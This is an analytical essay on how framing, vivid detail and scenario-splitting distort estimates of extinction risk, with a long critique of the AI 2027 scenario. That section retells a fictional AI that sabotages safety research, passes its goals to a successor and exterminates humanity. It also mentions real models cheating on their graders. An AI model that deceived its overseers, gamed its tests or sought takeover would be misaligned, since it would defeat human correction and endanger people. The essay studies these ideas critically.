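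Counting probably helps because people can picture the men who are over 55 and have had heart attacks as part of the larger group who have had heart attacks. Someone forecasting extinction could likewise imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask in how many humanity dies out, and in how many of those a machine is responsible. This would stop her from rating extinction by machine as more likely than extinction overall, but it wouldn't make her estimate of overall extinction risk any more accurate.

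*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the errors more charitably, proposing that people roughly follow probability theory but make random mistakes. Its data come from 83 people who judged 12 pairs of ordinary weather events, such as rain and wind. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of their answers, even though the questions contained no story.

Suppose that, based on her memory of the weather, a woman would put the chance of rain at 20% and the chance of rain with wind at 18%, but each estimate has a random error of typically about 5 percentage points. She will rate rain with wind as more likely than rain nearly 40% of the time. If her memory supported only 5% for rain with wind, this would happen less than 2% of the time. On this account, many conjunction errors are weak evidence about how stories affect judgment, because they appear whenever the two true probabilities are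 close.

Random error can't be the whole explanation, though. If errors are equally likely to go either way, people should rank the combination as more probable at most half the time, but 89% of the undergraduates ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The kind of detail also matters. When asked about a man picked at random, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person. Details seem to raise an estimate most when they supply a cause or make the scenario more coherent.

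### Insurance and newspapers

A study by Johnson and colleagues (1993), which Yudkowsky describes, found a similar effect on what people would pay. The researchers asked separate groups of Wharton business students who were due to travel to Bangkok how much they would spend on terrorism insurance. On average, students would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, flights included.

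How much someone will pay doesn't directly measure how likely they think an event is. A student might pay more because a terrorist attack on a plane frightens them, without believing it is more likely than an attack somewhere on the trip. But the study supports Yudkowsky's worry about spending, since a donor who reacts the same way might give more to prevent one frightening catastrophe than to protect against all of them.

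News coverage might distort judgments over a longer period. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people how many deaths various causes produced. Respondents greatly overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and wrongly thought that murder killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer did. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, people's errors correlated strongly with selective reporting in each paper (0.85 and 0.89).

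These correlations don't show that newspapers caused the errors. Editors may cover murders because readers already find them memorable, in which case that memorability would explain both the coverage and the errors. Some of the pattern would appear even without newspapers, because an estimate of something very rare has much more room to be too high than too low. Human extinction also differs from every cause of death on Lichtenstein's list because newspapers have never reported a case of it, though they have reported plenty of warnings and films about it.

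Vividness alone may have less effect than these studies suggest. The cleanest test gives two groups the same information, colourfully presented to one and dully to the other. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of this kind in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid messages were more persuasive. They suggested that vividness might matter more outside the laboratory, where people can ignore a dull message. The mixed results for *The Day After Tomorrow* also show that a dramatic presentation doesn't reliably make a danger seem more probable. In the Poland experiment, the researchers changed the information itself by adding a claim that supplied a reason for the break in relations.

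### Splitting a future into cases

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he divides them into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better, but the blog review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise in which they lost this advantage.

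Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into more specific scenarios, with different combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. When the experts gave each scenario a probability, the average total rose to 158%, and to 209% among foxes.

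Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, according to the blog post *Mind Wide Open*. They probably knew enough to find a plausible route to almost any outcome, and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously. Hedgehogs were more inclined to scoff at odd possibilities, which protected them. Tetlock wrote that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", which made it hard for people to keep the alternatives in mind.

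The direction of the error is clear in this experiment because the probabilities should total 100%. The exercise also made people less accurate, since they raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Tetlock had the experts adjust their figures to add up to 100% again, but this didn't return the foxes to where they had started, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

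Scaling the estimates down so that they add up to 100% may not remove the distortion. In a hypothetical example, someone begins with a 20% chance that Canada will break up and an 80% chance that it won't. After going through a dozen scenarios, she raises these to 70% and 88%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 44% and 56%, so her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled although she has learned nothing new. That estimate rose more because there were many dramatic ways Canada could break up that she hadn't considered, whereas staying together was already the ordinary case.

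This inflation is a problem for anyone who follows Bostrom's advice to look for dull ways humanity could end. The woman in the example of his correction added up six scenarios and got 18%. If listing them inflated her total as much as it did for the average expert on Canada, she would have said about 11% when asked directly for the chance of extinction. That wouldn't make 11% the better estimate, because people also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. The right figure could lie between the two. A useful precaution is to include humanity's survival among the cases and spend as long imagining how it could happen as she spent on extinction. Otherwise, she has no way to tell when her total is too large.

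Scenarios don't always make forecasts worse. In a later tournament funded by the US government, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in scenario methods. This group forecast more accurately than people who had no training, though training in probability helped more. The scenario course taught people to consider more possibilities, but it also warned them about predicting too much change and about probabilities that add up to more than 100%. This fits Tetlock's results fairly well, because his experts imagined many futures at once with little to restrain them.

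### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect comes from research on extinction itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

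The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament participants' estimates. Researchers then surveyed the same pool again, but gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

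Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The research programme in the example for Price's rule broke even at 1 in 800,000, so the first estimate would easily justify it, but the second would not.

The researchers changed two things at once, so the survey can't show how much each contributed.

| | No examples | Ten examples of known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not asked |
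| Answer as "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The examples may have acted as anchors. People who had just read about lightning and future presidents had very small numbers in mind, and their median answer was just below the chance of a newborn becoming president. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director Ezra Karger described a follow-up in which his team removed the smallest probabilities from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number still on it. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have chosen whatever number seemed to mean "extremely unlikely".

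The response format could also affect estimates even when no examples are given. Percentages remind people of numbers between 1 and 99, and anyone who wants to say one in a million has to write 0.0001%. One reader of the institute's announcement thought that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although they are equal. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might therefore express the same feeling as 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other.

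Another reader proposed an experiment that would help separate the explanations. One group would see very small probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see fairly large ones written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter most, and the second group should give lower estimates if the format matters most.

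The lower figure, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes combined, is an extraordinarily confident estimate. It leaves almost no room for nuclear war, engineered viruses, AI or anything unforeseen. People gave it after seeing a list of some real probabilities, but a list containing coins and lightning hardly seems to justify such confidence. The 5% figure isn't well supported either. Karger mentioned that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

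Examples of known probabilities can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning deaths, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was at least 20 times too low. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether giving such examples would work on average.

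The institute also had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke in 2024. One of its employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on them because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had views on the subject. The reader who raised the problem replied that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 6% would become about 1 in 17,000.

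The institute had already listed finding better ways to elicit low probabilities as a research aim in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. By 2024 it had begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers, such as how many people are killed by lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Karger thought researchers could then use the best methods for questions about extinction.

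### What carries over to extinction

The distortions differ greatly in size. Added detail raised average estimates by a factor of about 1.4 for the flood and 3.4 for the invasion of Poland. Splitting Canada's future into cases raised the total by a factor of about 1.6, or 2.1 among foxes. Changing the format and adding examples lowered the estimated probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000. If two surveys give very different probabilities of human extinction, a reader should therefore check how the researchers asked the question before attributing the difference to the respondents.

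The results for added detail make the factor of two in the worked example of Bostrom's correction look reasonable, but they don't confirm it. Tversky and Kahneman added one clause to a question and measured the effect immediately, whereas Bostrom was concerned with a lifetime of stories. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did assign small probabilities to a rare political crisis, which is closer to judging extinction risk than guessing Linda's job is. Field's experiment on AI experts tested more directly whether reading about a danger increases concern and found no clear effect, but his participants did not estimate the probability of a particular story.

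It is harder to know whether the remedies work for existential risks. People can check their estimates for bee stings and heart attacks against recorded counts, but no such counts exist for human extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, but this doesn't show which group is better at judging extinction by 2100. Tetlock has argued that even surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to classes of similar events that give forecasters a base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* replies that extinction from AI is far more unusual than any of these events, and that people have suggested poor comparisons for it, such as the extinction of animal species or the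 industrial revolution.

Practice estimating risks such as lightning and falling fridges could still teach people the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which many seem not to know. That would make their answers about extinction more consistent across formats. Whether those answers would also be more accurate depends on how well people understand the dangers.

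## The dispute over the AI 2027 scenario

Experiments on scenarios usually add a sentence or two to a question, whereas AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which artificial intelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the prose more engaging. They published it in April 2025, and it soon had a large audience. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's promises, called it effective as fiction in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* and wished people would take it less seriously.

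### The plot and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, the company's best model. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer. By September its successor, Agent-4, is producing a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

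Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 ends up with goals that conflict with the company's, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

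In the "race" ending they carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Governments let it build robot factories, and once it no longer needs people, it kills them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to systems whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. In its own summary, the AI Futures Project says this gives the committee "power over the fate of humanity", which the committee happens to use fairly well.

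### What the authors thought was likely

AI 2027 gives no probability for its whole story. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the dates show roughly their mode, or most likely year, and that their medians were later. Someone might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year. That would make 2027 the most likely year, but leave an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never.

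Many readers took the scenario's title as a confident prediction. Kokotajlo replied to one of them on the AI Futures Project's blog, recalling that his median forecast for human-level AI had been 2028 and Eli Lifland's had been 2030 or 2032. Newspapers later confused the group's old and new forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected the reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* but admitted they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

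In *50*, a podcast episode, Filan (2026) asked Lifland which parts of the story he had believed. Lifland said the authors had tried to choose the likeliest option on the big questions, such as timing, whether the AI would have the wrong goals, and how far the government would get involved. They then had to invent details they knew were improbable. He thought the particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also thought there was less than a 50% chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, though he said many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

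Lifland pointed out that a writer can't just pick the most likely event at every step. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month. But over two years the chance of at least one is about 52%, so a story with none would be too calm. He thought AI 2027 should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would then have called each one far-fetched. A scenario can therefore include a realistic number of strange events even if each one is unlikely.

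### Why write a scenario at all

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policies by writing scenarios, because deciding what happens next forces the writer to address awkward details that an abstract plan can leave out. One example is the proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining made sense when machines replaced some jobs and created others. But anyone writing a scenario in which AI can do all office work has to say which jobs the workers move to, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before AI can do them too.

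The group found a similar gap in its own next scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The writers added an emergency programme to develop it and changed their policy priorities as a result. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the finished plan calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

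Lifland told Filan that, when writing the slowdown ending, the authors had tried to make it a happy one in which making AI safe took more than two or three months, but could not find a version that seemed realistic. Their failure shows how much their hopes depended on the problem being easy. It is weaker evidence about the world, because other writers might have found it easier to imagine politicians cooperating.

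A detailed forecast also lets other people say exactly where they disagree. The AI Futures Project offered to bet with critics and to pay $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

The scrutiny post acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. Stating probabilities within the story, such as the government nationalising an AI company "with 38% probability", would be awkward, so readers can't tell which parts the authors are sure of. Writing out a future in detail can also make it seem more likely to the writer, and the post says the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise warns that planners are more prone to anchoring when they use a single scenario. GO-Science, the British government's science office, tries to avoid this in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six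 major uncertainties to produce five contrasting futures.

### Objections to the story form

Marcus compares the scenario's appeal to the Linda problem. Other critics add that a story can persuade through coherence alone. When each event seems to follow naturally from the last, readers may feel that the ending is likely, even though a different ending to the same opening could feel just as natural. The scenario's own two endings both follow plausibly from the same committee meeting, so readers need some other kind of evidence to judge which is likelier.

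Marcus also complains that "AI 2027" analyses no alternatives and gives no probabilities for its steps. The complaint is fair to the main story but less fair to the appendices, which contain probability distributions for the dates and several hypotheses about an AI's goals. He calls the appendix on coding thoughtful, but observes that it shows only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027. He found that just one of the three forecasts in its opening graph gave this even a 50% chance.

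He illustrates how improbable the story is by supposing that it needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which gives odds of about 1 in 26 billion that all eight happen. That result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If each event had a 50% chance, the odds would be 1 in 256, and at 80% each the chance would be about 17%. The events also aren't independent. Lifland argued that if AI learns to do all coding soon, that would suggest progress needs less computing power and research than people had feared, so the later advances should come sooner too.

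Even if done correctly, this calculation would give only the probability of the whole story. Marcus writes that the scenario fails if any single step fails, but the danger doesn't depend on every step. OpenBrain's AI could still turn against people even if China failed to steal Agent-2.

His demand for causes is a better criticism. He thought AI 2027 never explained how each AI system would lead to the next, and he compared the "neuralese recurrence" in Agent-3 to *Star Trek*'s "positronic brain". But the name misled him. The term refers to letting a model pass its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing its thoughts down as text, and AI 2027 cites a 2024 paper in which Meta researchers had already tried it. AI 2027 also acknowledged that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company used the technique in its best models. Its prediction that the technique would become worthwhile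 by April 2027 was a guess.

### Objections to the timelines model

The date in the title depends heavily on a model that could be wrong even if every scene in the story were plausible. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes two methods. The simpler one starts from a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since. The forecasters extended this trend until an AI could complete tasks long enough to suggest it was a superhuman coder.

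They gave roughly equal weight to steady doubling and to doubling that kept speeding up. In the second version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore goes to infinity in under four years and passes any threshold before then, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 billionths of a second. Critics objected that AI 2027 had little evidence for the 10% figure and at first treated it as certain, even though it greatly affects the result.

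Lifland defends the curve by arguing that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, so the trend has to speed up at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will speed up, but it doesn't establish when, and he agreed that choosing the curve's shape was one of the method's biggest weaknesses. He accepted some of the critics' technical points and changed the model, but rejected their view that this kind of forecasting has little value.

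The second method starts from the date when AI masters a set of research tasks and adds the time it would need to learn whatever it still can't do. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* replied that people usually discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had contributed to the timelines, argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that an AI could do well on eight-hour tasks in a controlled setting and still be very far from replacing a company's best engineer.

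The authors have since revised their dates, first later, then earlier. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These objections weaken the scenario's timeline much more than its case that AI is dangerous. If superhuman coding arrives in 2035, people will have longer to learn how to control AI, but the race ending could still happen.

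### The record so far

The scenario's authors have graded it twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%. The table shows some of the individual predictions.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
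|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Begins mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

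The predictions about China's technology have held up better than the one about its politics. The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues still thought that reasonable, though they weren't sure of the true figure. They also cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones, fairly close to the six months in the scenario.

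The authors graded their own forecasts, and their choices about what to compare affected the scores. In August they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for the coding test, so the rise from 65% partly reflects a different list of predictions. They had also published a time horizon graph with a mistake in it. AI's actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the original curve.

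Other forecasters made similar errors. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and another group, examines a wider forecasting survey. The survey's participants overestimated the coding test score (they predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

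Marcus's own expectations had mixed results. He seriously doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and AI 2027's first self-grading partly supports him, since AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the research. But he also expected AI agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was already earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

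The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the quantity that matters most to the plot and the hardest to measure. An early METR trial found that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, an estimate METR thought was too low. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the speedup at four times on average. All of these figures are for coding, and the effect on research as a whole is probably smaller because experiments also need computing power.

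### How far early successes support the later steps

Kokotajlo measures actual progress against the scenario. If events are roughly on track but moving at 75% of the predicted speed, he expects the later steps to arrive correspondingly late. This is sensible for steps that have the same causes as the early ones. More computing power and better algorithms produced the progress of 2025 and 2026, and if both keep improving, they should also bring superhuman coding closer. That progress is much less informative about whether a powerful AI would want to harm people, or what a committee would do about it.

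Suppose a reader thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. She gives a catastrophe a 20% chance if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, so her overall credence in catastrophe is 11%. Several predictions about revenue and coding then come true, which she thinks was four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. Her credence in fast progress rises to 80%, and her credence in catastrophe rises to about 16%. More successful predictions of this kind can't raise her credence in catastrophe above 20%, because they are evidence only about how fast AI is improving.

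Some early observations bear on the later steps. In the story, Agent-4 gets the wrong goals because its training rewards work that looks good as well as work that is good. AI 2027 cites a real case in which OpenAI's researchers caught models cheating on the tests that graded them. The 20% should rise if companies keep finding such behaviour in better models and can't get rid of it, and fall if they find a reliable cure.

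A failed prediction makes the scenario's outcome less likely only if it removes a cause of that outcome. China's failure to merge its AI projects counts against the scenario's account of Chinese politics. But China's main role in the scenario is to make OpenBrain afraid to slow down, and American rivals less than two months behind could have the same effect.

AI 2027 warned that its forecasts were much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and said the advance from research assistant to superintelligence could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it described. It compared predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

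### Reading a detailed scenario

A reader who finishes the race ending might feel that it has a 10% chance of coming true. She can check this feeling in four steps.

1. **Separate the core claim from the decorative detail.** She crosses out one detail at a time and asks whether the disaster could still happen. OpenBrain, the Chinese theft, the leaked memo and the year 2027 can all go. Three claims remain: that companies build AI far more capable than people, that it has harmful goals which nobody corrects in time, and that it takes permanent control. Killing everyone is a further claim, but a permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe.

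2. **Estimate the core claim directly.** She puts the story aside and considers the period up to 2050. She gives the first claim 60%, the second 20% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. Multiplying these gives 6%. (The figures are only an illustration.)

3. **List other routes to the same outcome.** A small group could use obedient AI to seize power permanently, as the committee in the slowdown ending could have done. Many AI systems could gradually take over without any dramatic crisis. She gives these and any other routes she can think of another 4% in total. She also spends as long imagining how things could go well.

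4. **Compare.** The story includes the core claim and adds details to it, so it can't have a 10% chance if the core claim has only 6%. She asks what the story taught her. Perhaps she had never considered that an AI that designs its successor could pass on its own goals. That is a reason to raise the second claim, say to 30%, which brings the core claim to 9%. If she gained only a clear picture of a tense meeting, she should leave the core claim at 6%. Either way, the story with all its details should get far less than the core claim.

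She can use the same list when news arrives. If AI companies' revenue keeps up with the scenario, she has a reason to raise the 60%, but not the 20% or the 50%.

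## How often absurd-sounding risks have proved real

People who call a scenario absurd are forecasting that it won't happen, and such forecasts go back far enough to have a record. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries it has been worse than saying "I don't know". He didn't mean that anything can happen. As far as he knew, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. (A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, since nobody then counted mass as a form of energy.)

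Another commenter objected that the sample included only things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, which is bound to make the people who dismissed them look bad. A fair test would include every prediction made in 1900, especially the absurd ones that failed. The commenter recalled a list of predictions from that year, of which perhaps half had come true or nearly so. But whoever wrote the list presumably left out anything he found absurd, so it is weak evidence of how absurd claims fared.

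Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics had a count of how often absurd-sounding risks have proved real, but we can still work out how many absurd claims would have to come true for him to be right.

### Scoring a dismissal

For a yes-or-no question, "I don't know" means a probability of 50%. Suppose one of ten absurd-sounding claims comes true. A forecaster who gave each claim 1% gave those results a probability of 0.01 × 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 1 in 109. A forecaster who gave each claim 50% did much worse, at 1 in 1,024, and one who gave each claim 10% did better than either, at about 1 in 26.

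The logarithmic score makes the same comparison by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. If a forecaster gives a claim the probability p, she scores ln p when it comes true and ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Every score is zero or less, and higher is better. If a share q of the claims comes true, her average score is

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

A forecaster who gives every absurd claim a 1% chance loses 4.61 points on each one that comes true and 0.01 on each one that doesn't, while a forecaster who admits ignorance by always saying 50% loses 0.69 either way. If q is the share of claims that come true, their average losses are equal when 4.61q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.69, which gives a q of about 15%. So always saying 1% does worse than always saying 50% only if more than about 15% of the claims come true.

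The table gives total scores over 100 claims.

| Probability given to every claim | None true | 1 true | 10 true | 20 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −69 | −69 | −69 | −69 |
| 10% | −11 | −13 | −33 | −54 |
| 1% | −1 | −6 | −47 | −93 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | −14 | −138 | −276 |

Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if a surprisingly large share of absurd ideas come true or if people who dismiss them mean probabilities far below 1%. The second is quite possible. One of his commenters noted that few people would call an idea absurd if they gave it as much as a 1% chance. Someone who means one in a million does worse than someone who gives every claim a 50% chance once about 5% of the claims come true.

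Giving absurd-sounding claims a low probability, such as 1%, is fairly safe, but going as low as one in a million gains little and risks a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability to each of 100 claims and is graded with a logarithmic scoring rule (using natural logs). If all the claims prove false, one in a million beats 1% by only one point. If ten prove true, it loses to 1% by 91 points. If just one proves true, it scores slightly worse than 10%, even though 10% is ten times too high.

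Extreme dismissals also look better than they should when compared with a 50% forecast, because ignorance rarely justifies 50% for a specific story. Ten rival accounts of how humanity will end can't each have an even chance. Someone who knows nothing about which of 20 outcomes will happen should give each 5%, and an extreme dismissal would find it much harder to be more accurate than that forecast than one of 50%.

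### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) recounts that Leo Szilard read about the remark in the newspapers and worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Less than twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

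Rutherford had good grounds for dismissing atomic power, because in the reactions he knew, experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. He was wrong to extend that finding to reactions nobody had discovered yet. Chemists did not discover uranium fission until 1938. An expert's ridicule is good evidence about mechanisms the expert has studied, but much weaker evidence that no other mechanism exists.

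The story is famous because Rutherford was so wrong, and people rarely retell the cases where a great physicist dismissed an idea and was right. Price tells it to warn scientists against closed minds, but also says that history offers far more fringe proposals that later work did not vindicate than ones it did.

### Burning the air and swallowing the Earth

Some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

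Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that made disaster more likely and still found that burning air would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it. They also recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The scenario was a false alarm, and it sounded absurd to anyone who had not seen the physics. But a few physicists had to do a calculation to refute it, and until they had, nobody was entitled to be sure. Someone who laughed it off would have been right without a good reason.

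Bostrom describes accelerator disasters as the modern counterpart of that worry. People later feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes, but a collision might also produce a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of nuclear matter. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter.

The worry about strangelets became public in 1999, when a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether a new accelerator at Brookhaven in New York could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek explained in the magazine why it could not, but mentioned strangelets as another speculative possibility, which he also thought implausible. After newspapers picked up the story, Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review, which found no credible danger.

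Much of the reassurance comes from cosmic rays, which cause collisions with far higher energy densities than accelerators do and have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter. Bostrom accepted that this was more reassuring than theory alone, but warned that something other than energy density might matter, and that accelerators might combine the relevant factors in a new way.

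Both the Brookhaven collider and the Large Hadron Collider have since run for years without harm, but this adds little to the case for their safety. Even if the risk had been one in a million per year, 25 years without a catastrophe would have been almost certain. The case for safety still rests mainly on evidence from cosmic rays and old stars.

Bostrom's remaining concern was that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so even if every disaster imagined so far is impossible, there might be a real one that nobody has thought of. That may be true, but no record could count against it, because it doesn't specify a particular event.

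### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and warned that escaped replicators might multiply until they had consumed all life on Earth. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some research altogether because of such dangers. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought the machines Drexler imagined were physically impossible.

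By 2002 Bostrom considered accidental grey goo less worrying than deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, placing them sixth and first in his rough ranking of sudden extinction risks. Engineers could guard against an accident by avoiding self-replication, making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild, keeping them in sealed containers, or designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He added that military pressure could make people abandon these safeguards, and compared this to nuclear physics, which could in principle have been used only for power stations but was also used for weapons.

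Two years later Drexler revised his account. He and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, because a fixed desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient, and could not replicate out of control. They still thought someone might build destructive replicators on purpose, but they worried more about new weapons and arms races.

This case could count as a miss or as unresolved, depending on how the claim is worded. The accidental version looks like a false alarm, and the man who raised it largely withdrew it after thinking harder about how the technology would work. Nobody has built the technology, so neither the deliberate version nor Smalley's objection has been tested.

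### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life generally uses only one. All known organisms make proteins from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. On its own it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms might be unable to recognise it, eat it or infect it.

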